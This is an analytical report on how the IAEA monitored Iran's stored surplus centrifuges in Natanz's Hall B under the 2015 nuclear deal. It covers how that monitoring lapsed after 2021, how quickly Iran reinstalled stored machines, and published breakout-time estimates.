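The replacement rule was still working after Iran had abandoned many of the deal's other limits. In the quarter to February 2021, Iran withdrew 97 IR-1s from the store as replacements, according to the IAEA report reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021). By then Iran was enriching uranium to 20 per cent and running 348 IR-2ms at the main plant, both contrary to the deal. It had still made no new IR-1s to replace broken ones, and all the equipment left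 in the store was under continuous monitoring. The report is dated 23 February 2021, the day Iran stopped the deal's extra monitoring.

Neither normal wear nor the April 2021 sabotage at Natanz seems to have greatly reduced the number of IR-1s Iran owned, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*.

### What verification cost

The IAEA put the cost of all its verification under the deal at €9.2 million a year. The 2021 report divides this into €3.0 million for Iran's Additional Protocol (an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and sites), €2.2 million for inspectors, and €4.0 million that relied on voluntary contributions. In 2016, the first year, the IAEA spent €8.5 million, all of it from voluntary contributions. Its member states later moved part of the cost to the regular budget. Monitoring that depends on annual donations is vulnerable, although in this case the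 pledges kept up with the need.

These figures do not separate out the cost of monitoring Hall B. The €9.2 million also paid for work on uranium mines, heavy water, centrifuge workshops and much else. Even if all of it had gone on the store, the cost would have been less than €700 a year for each stored machine. The €9.2 million excludes whatever Iran spent on moving and keeping the equipment. The IAEA also already had inspectors at Natanz under its ordinary safeguards agreement.

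Money would be an even smaller obstacle for scanners, because the cheapest EUV scanner costs more than ten times as much as a year of verification in Iran. Inspecting a chip plant would be a different kind of work, but even a system several times as expensive as Iran's would cost less per year than one scanner.

### Pipes and electronics in the same store

Because the pipework and inverters went into storage too, Iran could not simply carry machines back to Hall A and connect them. If the deal had left the valves, pressure transducers and frequency inverters unmonitored, Iran could also have used them to equip a secret plant, since they work with newly built centrifuges as well as old ones. For chipmaking, the equivalent decision would be whether to seal only the scanners or also the machines that coat and develop the wafers.

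However, Hall B held almost everything Iran needed to rebuild its cascades, including parts that would have been hard to buy again. The final deal did not adopt Albright's suggestion to destroy a few of these parts, so the only delay to rebuilding was the work of reinstalling the equipment.

### Storage in the same plant

Nearly nine-tenths of the stored centrifuges came from Natanz, and most of them only had to move from one hall of the main plant to the other. Iran therefore did not have to send thousands of delicate machines by road, and inspectors did not have to follow them. The IAEA already worked at the plant and could visit any part of it daily on request. Spares were also close to the cascades that needed them.

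Storing the surplus centrifuges in Hall B also made them convenient to reinstall, because the distance between the halls added almost nothing to the time Iran would need to refill Hall A.

The parties put some distance between Fordow, the better protected plant, and its surplus centrifuges, but accepted that the rest would stay close to where they had been running. To restore the emptied wing at Fordow, Iran would have had to take centrifuges out of a monitored hall at Natanz, drive them to Fordow and install them there, where inspectors could also visit daily.

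Hall B was meant to be a store only temporarily. Under paragraph 53, Iran was to start installing the infrastructure for IR-8 centrifuges there after year ten, when the IAEA would still have had five years left to monitor the stored machines.

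## What seals and cameras can prove, and how that proof was lost in Iran

The IAEA could monitor Hall B with seals, cameras and visits. These can show that a machine is still in its store and that nobody has used it, but they can't show that its owner has no others elsewhere. They also depend on the owner's cooperation, because the owner can stop inspectors from checking the seals or collecting the recordings. Iran cut back this access in stages from February 2021, and by November 2026 it had kept inspectors out of Natanz for 17 months.

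### How an inspector uses a seal

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes a sealing system as a container, a wire or cable that holds it shut, and a seal that joins the ends of the wire. The container can be a cask, a cabinet or a whole room. An inspector has to examine all three.

The simplest seal in wide use is the metal cap seal, a copper and brass device no larger than a coin, which the IAEA introduced in the 1960s. Wagman, in *Small device, big effect*, and Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, describe how inspectors use it:

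1. Before issuing a seal, IAEA staff number it and record the unique markings on its inner surfaces.
2. At the site, the inspector runs a wire around the item or through its closure, threads the wire into the base of the seal and snaps the cap on.
3. On a later visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container for signs of tampering.
4. The inspector then cuts the wire, removes the seal and fits a new one.
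5. At IAEA headquarters in Vienna, staff compare the markings inside the old seal with the record.

If the markings match and nothing is damaged, the IAEA can conclude that the seal is the one its inspector fitted and that the container has stayed shut. But if someone opened a store the day after a visit, inspectors could not notice until they came back, and they would need the result from Vienna to be sure that a seal was genuine. At Natanz they could ask for access every day, so the wait for the next visit could have been short.

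The IAEA has since developed a seal of aluminium and polycarbonate that inspectors can check on the spot. They take three photographs of the seal when they attach it and compare them with new ones at their next visit. A hand-held reader records who attached and checked the seal, where and when, according to the IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology*. The IAEA planned to use this seal more widely from 2023, which was too late for Hall B.

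Inspectors can also check a fibre-optic seal called COBRA on the spot. The seal, which the IAEA was already using in 2016, has a loop made from a cable of many plastic fibres instead of a wire. Closing it cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shining through the cable forms a unique pattern. The inspector photographs this pattern at the start and again at each visit. According to Fournier, the IAEA used about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually together with metal ones.

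Unlike these seals, the IAEA's electronic seal, EOSS, records the date, time and duration of every opening, which it stores in encrypted memory. It sends a pulse of light through a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, and inspectors can read up to 32 linked seals through one connection. The main batteries last two years. Plant staff may attach or detach an electronic seal themselves, because inspectors can later compare the stored times with the work the staff declared.

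Paragraph 67.1 of Annex I to the Iran deal required Iran to let the IAEA use electronic seals that send their status within nuclear sites to inspectors, as well as devices that measure enrichment levels continuously. The IAEA's first use of its new online enrichment monitor was at Natanz in January 2016. Iran was still allowing both technologies in February 2021, according to the IAEA report reproduced by the UN Security Council.

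An inspector at Natanz could therefore learn that a seal had been opened without walking to each one. But the paragraph mentioned only communication within the sites, not a link to Vienna. The IAEA has sent monitoring data off-site from other countries since 1997, and had 140 surveillance systems connected this way in 2010. A state that ends cooperation can cut off such a link, but the IAEA keeps the data it has already received.

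No seal is impossible to defeat, so the IAEA has independent experts test each type for weaknesses and often combines seals with other measures.

### Why seals need cameras and counts

A seal can show that someone has opened a door, but not what they did inside. Iran often had a legitimate reason to open Hall B, to take out replacements for failed IR-1s. Each time, a seal on the door would have provided no further evidence until an inspector resealed it. Cameras could cover the interval by showing how many machines were removed. The IAEA's quarterly reports described the store as under continuous monitoring but did not list the devices used.

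Cameras work best in storage areas, where few ordinary activities look like the removal of an item. The IAEA typically installs at least two to cover the whole area. They take still pictures, which use less battery power than film and are easier to review. The IAEA sets the time between pictures so that anyone moving an item would appear in at least two, which also show the direction of movement.

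According to Fournier, the interval between camera pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more, and can be longer in a store where moving anything requires a crane. Workers can move a centrifuge much faster than a cask of spent fuel, so a centrifuge store presumably needs more frequent pictures. A chipmaking scanner would be closer to the cask in how long it takes to move.

Cameras can't show what is inside a closed crate, and their pictures are useless as proof if the lights fail. Where an item is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers it with two measures that would not fail for the same reason, such as a seal and a camera. It also uses seals to protect the cameras.

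Inspectors first have to count the stored machines in person and check that they are what the owner declared, because seals and cameras can't establish how many were there to begin with. Seals and cameras then let inspectors rely on that count without repeating it, adjusting only for withdrawals they have confirmed. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

If the record has a gap, inspectors have to establish the inventory again, which a 1977 article in the IAEA Bulletin called very costly and time-consuming. Centrifuges are easier to inventory than the nuclear material the article discussed, which inspectors have to measure as well as count. But a new count only shows how many machines are there that day. Even if the number were correct, inspectors could not rule out that the owner had used some of the machines during the gap and put them back.

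### Machines outside the store

As long as the record was unbroken, the IAEA could confirm that the surplus centrifuges were still in Hall B. It could also be confident that Iran was not using them, because a centrifuge in storage is not connected to pipes, power or a supply of uranium gas. If a machine were sealed in its working position, inspectors would need separate evidence that it was not running, such as a seal on its power supply.

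The record of the store could not show whether Iran had centrifuges anywhere else. To check for those, the deal relied on other measures, including the Additional Protocol and surveillance of rotor and bellows production. It also set up a 15-year mechanism for settling disputes over access quickly, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

In June 2025, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the Israeli bombing started that morning. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel complex that was among the targets, but the IAEA has not been able to confirm this. Iran could have equipped a plant like this with newly made centrifuges without touching Hall B, in which case even perfect monitoring of the store would have given no warning.

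### Iran keeps the recordings

The IAEA's authority to monitor the store came from the deal, not from the ordinary safeguards agreement Iran concluded in the 1970s. *Iran and the IAEA* (IAEA Bulletin, 2016) listed continuous surveillance of centrifuge storage among Iran's voluntary "transparency measures", which went beyond even the Additional Protocol. Ordinary safeguards also require consent for the use of seals. Under the European agreement that *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) describes, for example, the IAEA may apply seals only if the parties have agreed to this and specified it in detailed arrangements.

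Iran could therefore end the monitoring of Hall B while keeping its safeguards agreement in force. To get sanctions lifted, its parliament had passed a law requiring the government to stop inspections beyond that agreement. On 15 February 2021 Iran notified the IAEA that on 23 February it would stop the voluntary measures, including the Additional Protocol, the use of modern technologies and the monitoring of centrifuge parts. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had warned four days earlier that the IAEA might never recover the knowledge it would need to resume its work.

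Grossi went to Tehran and on 21 February reached a temporary technical understanding that the IAEA would continue its "necessary" monitoring for up to three months. The monitoring equipment kept running, but Iran held the recordings and was to hand them over at an unspecified later date. With complete recordings, the IAEA could then have reconstructed what had happened in the meantime. The two sides extended the arrangement by a month in May, and it lapsed on 24 June.

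This plan depended on regular maintenance. Inspectors had to replace memory cards and batteries at least every three months, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021). For comparison, an older portable IAEA camera ran for up to 100 days on its batteries and stored up to 150,000 pictures, or about one a minute over that time. The service due on 24 August 2021 did not take place. On 12 September Grossi announced a deal, brokered by Russia, that let inspectors service the equipment so it could keep recording. Iran still refused to release any data collected since February.

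By then the IAEA had already lost some recordings at Karaj, where Iran made centrifuge parts. After sabotage there in June, Iran removed four cameras and later showed them to the IAEA. One had been destroyed and another badly damaged. The IAEA recovered data from three, but the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, and it asked Iran to explain. Albright and colleagues thought the record probably had serious gaps, particularly in centrifuge manufacturing and assembly, and that the damage to continuity of knowledge might be irreversible.

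The IAEA also lost track of withdrawals from Hall B when Iran needed unusually many replacements. According to the same analysis, an explosion at Natanz on 11 April 2021 had destroyed at least half of the centrifuges installed in the main plant. Inspectors could still visit the plant under the safeguards agreement, and they saw it recover. It had 29 IR-1 cascades enriching uranium in late August, up from 15 about three months earlier. But without the recordings, the IAEA could not report how many replacements had come out of storage.

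In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed to monitor the deal. Until then, the IAEA could hope to fill at least part of the gap if Iran ever released the recordings. After the removal, there were presumably no new recordings of the store.

### The strikes and the dispute over access

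The IAEA could track Iran's enriched uranium for longer because the safeguards agreement covered it. Inspectors lost track of it only when Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025. The IAEA's figure for uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent is still 440.9 kg. The agency should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but it has not been able to since the strikes.

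The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing Khamenei and other senior officials. The Associated Press lists military targets such as air defences, missile sites and airfields. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported that the attackers also struck nuclear sites (*Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end*, 2026), but according to Murphy, there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025.

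Iran has refused access to the bombed sites throughout the war, although its stated conditions have changed. In August its atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded an approved protocol for inspecting damaged sites in wartime (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In September Iran called it "irrational" to expect routine inspections under attack (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026).

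By November Iran wanted more than a protocol. In a joint statement with China and Russia, it said inspectors could return only if the attacks ended, all threats were removed and there were credible assurances that neither would recur. Iran told the IAEA that it was still firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed. As evidence of good faith, the three governments cited Iran's approval of every inspection scheduled in 2026 at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Bushehr is the only site that inspectors have visited since the June 2025 strikes, most recently on 12–15 September.

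Iran argues that the attacks caused the disruption. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In a statement to the IAEA's board, Iran also suggested that the demand for immediate inspections was meant to gather intelligence for another attack. It pointed to a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

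The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the same board meeting, on 19 November, that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out and that the inspectors had long been ready to return. The four countries accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The IAEA had offered to resume work at short notice and encouraged Iran to consider gradual steps.

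Iran's argument is strongest on the uranium, since inspectors were still checking it when the bombing began. The bombing does not explain the loss of monitoring at Hall B, because Iran had ended it more than four years earlier. That was a political choice, though Iran would trace it to the US withdrawal from the deal in 2018 and the sanctions that followed.

The four governments did not really answer Iran's security concern. An inspection would show which equipment and material had survived and where it was, which an attacker would also want to know. But Iran wants assurances that the United States is unlikely to give during a war, so its conditions could keep inspectors out indefinitely.

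### What is known of the machines in Hall B

There appears to be no public count of what Hall B contained after February 2021, when Iran ended the extra monitoring.

Iran had put about 12,200 IR-1s into storage. If it used about 300 a year as replacements, as it did in 2016 and 2017, about 10,700 were left in February 2021. After the April explosion, Iran may have needed more than 2,500 to refill its IR-1 cascades, depending on how many machines had survived. As a rough estimate, the store could therefore have held between 8,000 and 10,700 IR-1s by September 2021. The number of IR-2ms is harder to estimate, because Iran was installing new cascades of them.

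The uncertainty has since grown. Without access, the IAEA cannot determine what the strikes of June 2025 did to the machines in Hall B. Iran could also have moved some of them in the three years between the removal of the cameras and the bombing. In November 2026 the IAEA again asked Iran to report the status of its enrichment plants, according to Reuters. Even if inspectors returned and counted the surviving machines, they would have to rely largely on Iran's records to learn whether the others had been installed, moved or destroyed.

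## How quickly stored centrifuges returned to use

When Iran began putting surplus centrifuges back to work in 2019, inspectors were still monitoring Hall B and could visit the enrichment plants daily. The IAEA's reports from then until early 2021 include dates for the first restarts, which can be used to check officials' and critics' earlier forecasts. Those forecasts ranged from three weeks to three years, though they did not all cover the same number of machines. Iran, which was not hurrying, took about two months to get enriched uranium from a reinstalled cascade.

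Forecasts and events are easiest to compare in cascades per month. The 13,000 surplus centrifuges amounted to about 77 cascades of roughly 170 machines each.

### Forecasts from three weeks to three years

The US energy secretary, Moniz (2015), told the Senate that the deal would keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. That promise depended partly on how fast Iran could reinstall the equipment it had removed. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) said Moniz had estimated that reinstalling all of it would take two to three years. That is two to three cascades a month. Another government on the American side of the talks assumed no more than two a month.

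Iran's past installation work gave these figures some support. Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the year after that, according to Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. At that rate, about 2.7 cascades a month, installing 13,000 machines would take 28 months. The commentary also said that rushing might backfire, because workers have to install, balance and spin up each machine, and centrifuges tend to break if workers are hasty or careless. However, sanctions may have slowed Iran in those years by making parts scarce, and a state with complete machines in storage would not have that problem.

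Albright accepted a rate of two cascades a month but doubted that it would leave Iran a year from a bomb. He expected Iran to reinstall its more powerful IR-2ms before its IR-1s, and so put breakout time at six to seven months. If Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, it would need nine to ten months, which he did not consider very different from a year given the uncertainties. Iran had never enriched uranium with IR-2ms at the main plant, but it had run one cascade of them at the pilot plant for several years. Most of the equipment for feeding in and collecting gas stayed in Hall A, which would also give Iran a head start. Albright wanted the United States to negotiate a way of dismantling the IR-2ms that would make them hard or impossible to use again.

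In July 2016, Iran's atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, gave a much shorter time. Warning the other parties to keep their side of the deal, he said that Iran could restore its earlier enrichment capacity within 45 days. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, found this plausible in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* (2016). He based his view on Iran's experience of making and installing more than 20,000 centrifuges, but gave no breakdown of the work.

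Salehi may have meant only the 24 cascades that had been enriching uranium at the main plant before Iran removed them, in which case Iran would have to install 16 a month. Heinonen took him to mean all 66 cascades removed from that plant, which would require installing about 45 a month. Reinstalling the machines would restore only Iran's enrichment capacity. Heinonen estimated that the machines in place before the deal would have needed another four to five months to turn natural uranium into enough material for a bomb.

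The shortest forecast came in February 2022, when the United States and Iran seemed close to reviving the deal. In *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, written for JINSA, Misztal and Ruhe (2022) allowed three weeks for Iran to take its equipment out of storage and reinstall it. By then Iran would have had about 1,850 advanced centrifuges to store, along with some 1,200 IR-1s. The advanced machines alone would fill 11 cascades, so reinstalling them in three weeks implies a rate of about 16 cascades a month. Misztal and Ruhe allowed the same three weeks in a second scenario with over 1,000 more advanced machines, which suggests the figure was a rough assumption. They expected a quick return because Iran had learned a great deal since 2019 and needed far fewer advanced machines than IR-1s for the same output.

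### The restarts of 2006 and 2019

Iran had broken IAEA seals on enrichment equipment once, long before the deal. It had suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, and it removed the seals at Natanz on 10 January 2006. In February it tested cascades of 10 and 20 machines at the pilot plant, and in April it produced enriched uranium with a full cascade of 164 IR-1s, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*. The restart took about three months, but Iran was still learning to run a cascade, so the work was probably more development than reinstallation. By late 2007 it had 18 cascades producing enriched uranium at the main plant.

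The clearest case of machines returning from Hall B came in autumn 2019. According to the IAEA (2019), Iran gave notice on 8 September that it would refit the pipes on two lines at the pilot plant for a cascade of 164 IR-4s and another of 164 IR-2ms. The deal had required Iran to move both cascades into storage. The IAEA reported that when inspectors visited 17 days later, workers were still refitting the pipes, but Iran had already started to reinstall the centrifuges. By November it was collecting enriched uranium from them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) confirms that Iran had taken these machines out of storage.

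Iran took about two months to refit the pipes, install 328 centrifuges and begin enriching uranium with them. These machines had spent more than three and a half years in Hall B. There is no public figure for how many failed, but storage evidently had not ruined them.

Fordow restarted faster because its cascades had never left the hall. On 5 November 2019 Iran asked inspectors to be at Fordow the next day. According to the IAEA, they watched Iran bring in a cylinder of natural UF6 from Natanz and connect the cylinder to the two cascades that had been spinning without uranium since January 2016. Iran first had to passivate the centrifuges by letting the gas react with their inner surfaces so that they would no longer absorb or contaminate it. It began enriching uranium the same month.

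The other four cascades took longer. Two had been idle for almost four years, and Iran had set two aside for making stable isotopes. Iran was enriching uranium with all six by January 2020, less than three months after its letter. Levite, a former senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission, criticised the deal for this in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* (2021). He argued that Iran had only partly made the required changes at Fordow and so could restart the plant quickly whenever it wished.

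A year later, Iran linked the Fordow cascades in pairs, as it had before the deal. On 1 January 2021, the IAEA circulated Iran's plan to make uranium enriched to 20 per cent there. On 4 January, inspectors confirmed that Iran had linked the six cascades into three pairs and was feeding uranium into them. Linking them took only a few days, unless Iran had prepared the pipes in advance.

### Five cascades in 140 days

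The largest documented return of advanced centrifuges to the main plant began in late 2020. Iran had already moved a cascade of 174 IR-2ms there from the pilot plant and started feeding it on 14 November, according to the IAEA (2020). Most of these machines must have been the ones Iran had taken out of Hall B a year earlier, since they came from the same line. On 2 December Iran told the IAEA it would install three more cascades, and in mid-February it added two to the plan.

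| Date | Days since notice | IR-2m cascades installed | IR-2m cascades enriching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2020 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 January 2021 | 59 | at least 2 | 2 |
| 21 February | 81 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 March | 95 | 4 | 3 |
| 31 March | 119 | at least 4 | 4 |
| 21 April | 140 | 6 | not stated |
| 24 May | 173 | 6 | 3 |

The figures up to 7 March come from IAEA reports. The next two come from news reports, *Iran installed advanced enriching machines in Natanz, IAEA says* (Shafaq News, 2021) and *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* (Murphy, 2021). The May figure, a drop to three working cascades after the explosion of 11 April, comes from the IAEA.

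Iran installed about 870 IR-2ms in 140 days, not counting the cascade from the pilot plant. That is about six machines a day, or 1.1 cascades a month. The total may be slightly lower, because the IAEA described the six cascades as holding "up to" 1,044 machines. Iran also installed two cascades of IR-4s in the plant during roughly the same period, so its overall installation rate was higher.

The first of the new cascades was enriching uranium 59 days after Iran's notice, close to the two months it took at the pilot plant in 2019. Work on later cascades overlapped, with workers installing one while another waited for gas. Iran installed the sixth particularly fast, in at most 45 days. Work on it had not begun on 7 March and was finished by 21 April.

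The IAEA's reports do not establish whether the 870 machines came from Hall B. The February 2021 report records IR-1s leaving the store as replacements, but it does not mention IR-2ms leaving or give another source for them. It also records that Iran was using newly made rotors in several cascades at the pilot plant, but it does not mention any in the IR-2ms at the main plant.

The IR-2ms probably came from Hall B. Iran had put about 1,170 of them into storage, and six cascades of 174 would have used 1,044. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) called the IR-2m deployment a "build-back", in contrast to a "build-up" of IR-4s and IR-6s, and suggested that Iran might have had trouble buying the tightly controlled materials for new IR-2ms. Still, Iran could have built some of the machines or kept some that it never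 declared.

### A pace set by politics

Iran chose when to take each step, and speed was not its main aim. When it exceeded the deal's uranium limits in 2019, it did so gradually rather than as fast as it could (The Jordan Times, *Iran commits new breach of nuclear deal, expands enrichment*, 2019). The installations of early 2021 put pressure on the new US president, Joe Biden, while the two governments argued over who should return to the deal first. A series of announced steps served this purpose better than a single rush, which would have used up Iran's bargaining power and might have provoked an attack.

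The plan shows that 140 days was not the minimum. Iran did not announce the fifth and sixth cascades until day 75, so for over half of the period it had not committed to installing them. A state in a hurry would have started all the cascades at once, with as many crews as it could find.

In another respect, the dates may make Iran look faster than it was, because they run from its notice to the IAEA. Iran could have trained crews, tested stored machines or prepared the floor before then. The main plant also already had cascade piping and feed systems designed for the IR-1, which the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 can all use. An observed restart shows that Iran could work at least that fast under those conditions, but the figure for five cascades can't simply be scaled up to 77.

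Iran installed new centrifuges much faster in later years. It added eight cascades at Natanz in about three months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). Using IAEA reports, Sharp (2026) estimated in *Coming Up Short* that Iran went on to reach a rate of nearly six cascades a month in 2025.

| Forecast or event | Cascades a month |
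|---|---|
| Moniz's forecast for all stored machines, 2015 | 2 to 3 |
| Salehi's claim, counting only previously working cascades, 2016 | 16 |
| Misztal and Ruhe's assumption, counting only advanced machines, 2022 | 16 |
| Installation of new machines, 2011–2013 | 2.7 |
| Return from storage to the pilot plant, 2019 | about 1 |
| IR-2ms at the main plant, 2020–2021 | 1.1 |
| Installation of new machines, three months to February 2025 | 2.7 |
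| Sharp's estimate for 2025 | about 6 |

No recorded installation rate is close to 16 cascades a month. Salehi's figure of 45 days may have been achievable in an all-out effort, but no one has demonstrated it. Moniz's estimate of two to three years fitted what Iran had done by 2015 but looks too long for what it could do ten years later. At six cascades a month, Iran could have reinstalled the whole surplus in about 13 months.

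### From restart to a bomb's worth of uranium

Iran would not have had to reinstall all its stored centrifuges to make a bomb. The centrifuges already running would have started enriching uranium for it at once, and each reinstalled cascade would have added to their output. Sharp's paper shows how these effects combine, using what Sharp calls a cartoon model.

The model begins with what the 2015 deal allowed, rounded to 5,000 SWU a year of working capacity and 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. The aim is 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. A balance of the U-235 going in and coming out gives the feed that each kilogram of product requires:

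F / P = (x_p − x_w) / (x_f − x_w) = (90 − 1.5) / (3.67 − 1.5) ≈ 41

Here x_p, x_w and x_f are the percentages of U-235 in the product, waste and feed. Sharp rounds the answer to 40, so Iran needs 1,000 kg of 3.67 per cent uranium. Enriching it to 90 per cent takes another 1,000 SWU, compared with roughly 1,700 SWU if 0.3 per cent U-235 were left in the waste. The figure is lower because Sharp assumes that Iran would discard waste at 1.5 per cent, using more uranium to finish sooner.

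Iran starts with 300 kg, so it has to make 700 kg more from natural uranium to reach 1,000 kg. At 4.7 SWU per kilogram, that takes about 3,300 SWU. The original machines supply 417 SWU a month. If Iran adds two cascades of IR-1s every month, each addition supplies another 28 SWU a month (340 a year), starting the following month. At that rate, Iran passes 1,000 kg in the seventh month.

The last 1,000 SWU take just under two more months, for a total of nine. This total assumes that Iran could rearrange its cascades for high enrichment instantly. Sharp adds time for that work and arrives at closer to a year. The three days at Fordow suggest that linking a few cascades can be quick, although rearranging an entire plant would be a bigger job.

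The same arithmetic shows what the stored machines were worth to Iran. The figures below include partial months, whereas Sharp uses whole months, and they leave out rearrangement. They are based on an output of 1 SWU a year for an IR-1 and 4 for an IR-2m.

| Machines Iran brings back | Months to 25 kg |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| IR-1s at two cascades a month | 8.3 |
| IR-2ms at the 2020–2021 pace of 1.1 cascades a month | 7.1 |
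| IR-2ms at two cascades a month, then IR-1s | 6.3 |

The more than 12,000 stored IR-1s would have shortened the time by about two months, because Iran could have reinstalled only a fraction of them before it had enough uranium. Fewer than 1,200 IR-2ms would have shortened it by three or four months. Even at the unhurried pace of 2020–2021, reinstalling IR-2ms would have saved more time than reinstalling IR-1s twice as fast, so Albright was right to single out the IR-2ms in 2015. His estimate of six to seven months, which he reached by a more detailed method, also agrees with the last row.

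Sharp then changes two inputs to match Iran's abilities in 2025, assuming that Iran installs six cascades a month and that each machine delivers 6 SWU a year. Each month of installation would then add about 6,000 SWU of annual capacity, more than the whole plant had at the start. Iran would have its 1,000 kg in just over three months, and the total time would fall to between four and five months.

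Better machines account for more of this change than faster installation. Iran would still need 5.4 months to collect the 1,000 kg if it installed six cascades of IR-1s a month, but about 4.5 months if it installed two cascades of the newer machines a month.

A stricter deal could not fully make up for the difference. Sharp also tests a deal that leaves Iran with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium. Breakout then takes six to seven months, less than under the 2015 deal, which left Iran with 5,060 machines running. Because a limit on installed machines can't go below zero, only limits on stored machines, production and knowledge could add more time.

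These results assume that Iran has enough finished centrifuges to install. In 2025 it may have been drawing on a stockpile. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) judged that the strikes that June had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges and its ability to make more. Sharp is less sure that Iran lost the ability to make more, since nobody outside the country knows what stocks survive or how far it has rebuilt its workshops. In *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026), Sharp and Nate Swanson argue that Iran's skills in making and running centrifuges survived the bombing.

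### How new production overtook the store

Because Iran could build centrifuges as well as store them, paragraphs 79 and 80 of the deal's Annex I required tracking for 20 years of rotor tubes and of bellows, the flexible joints that connect the tubes in longer models. Iran had to declare every tube and bellows it possessed, including those inside finished centrifuges, and report any changes, and inspectors could count and number them. Iran also had to declare the machines that made these parts. The IAEA could monitor the machines continuously to check that they were producing parts only for permitted centrifuges.

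No centrifuge can run without a rotor, so a complete list of tubes would set a limit on how many centrifuges Iran could have:

Rotor tubes declared = tubes in installed machines + tubes in stored machines + loose tubes + tubes confirmed destroyed

A missing tube would suggest that a machine was missing too. A new tube would appear on the list before Iran could install it, giving other states some warning.

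The method depended on a complete starting list. Albright pointed out in 2015 that counting declared tubes could not reveal undeclared ones. Some experts thought Iran had already made up to 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, although only roughly 1,200 were known. To test a declaration, inspectors would need to know how much maraging steel and carbon fibre, the specialised materials used in rotors, Iran had imported. They could then estimate how many rotors it could have made. The deal did not clearly oblige Iran to supply this import history.

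Inspectors saw the expansion begin. On 24 September 2019 they found Iran making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the IAEA had not been monitoring, although the agency was still monitoring the manufacturing process. By February 2021 the IAEA had verified that Iran was using its declared equipment to make centrifuges the deal did not permit. Iran ended the agency's access to the monitoring recordings that month. Tracking the parts gave inspectors warning but did not physically limit what Iran could make.

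Sabotage slowed production for a time. Iran had built an assembly centre at Natanz to make several thousand advanced centrifuges a year, but attacks there in 2020 and at Karaj in 2021 cut the rate to several hundred, according to the 2021 survey by Albright's institute. Iran still had about 2,100 advanced centrifuges installed by November 2021, and they could enrich about 48 per cent more uranium than the 6,290 IR-1s then in place.

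Salehi and the institute disagreed on when Iran regained its earlier capacity. Salehi said in April 2021 that Iran had 16,500 SWU, more than before the deal, according to JNS's *A day before Natanz blast, Iran nuclear chief says centrifuges activated*. The institute found in December that Iran had still not exceeded its earlier total. They may have assumed different outputs per machine, since a centrifuge in a cascade delivers less than its theoretical capacity. Either way, Iran took more than a year and a half from its first breaches in July 2019 to regain that capacity, far longer than the 45 days Salehi had said were possible.

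By February 2025 Iran had produced so many new centrifuges that the store made up little of its advanced capacity. It had nearly 13,355 advanced centrifuges installed, about ten times as many as it had put into Hall B. Its 39 IR-2m cascades alone would have held almost 6,800 machines, and at least five out of six of these must have come from somewhere other than the declared store. Even a perfect guard on Hall B would have kept only a small part of this capacity out of use.

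### Storing, exporting or destroying advanced machines

The question of what to do with surplus centrifuges came up again in 2021 and 2022, when the United States and Iran negotiated over reviving the deal. Under the original terms, Iran would have put its advanced machines back into storage. Albright's institute argued in its 2021 survey that Iran should destroy them, estimating that breakout would take only five to six months if Iran stored them instead. That estimate left out any centrifuges Iran might build during the breakout, so the real time could be shorter.

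Misztal and Ruhe reached a similar result and wanted Iran to destroy its advanced machines or ship them out. Their estimate had five steps:

1. Three weeks to reinstall the stored machines.
2. Fifteen weeks to produce about 590 kg of 3.67 per cent uranium.
3. Two weeks to rearrange the cascades.
4. Almost five weeks to reach 20 per cent.
5. A week and a half to reach 90 per cent.

They gave the total as 6.5 months by treating a month as four weeks, but it is about six calendar months. If Iran first completed its planned expansion, the total would fall to 19 weeks, which is about 4.4 calendar months rather than the 4.8 months they gave.

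The three weeks for reinstallation are the least certain part of this estimate, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Enrichment takes 21 of the 26 weeks. If reinstallation took nine weeks instead of three, breakout would still take less than seven and a half months.

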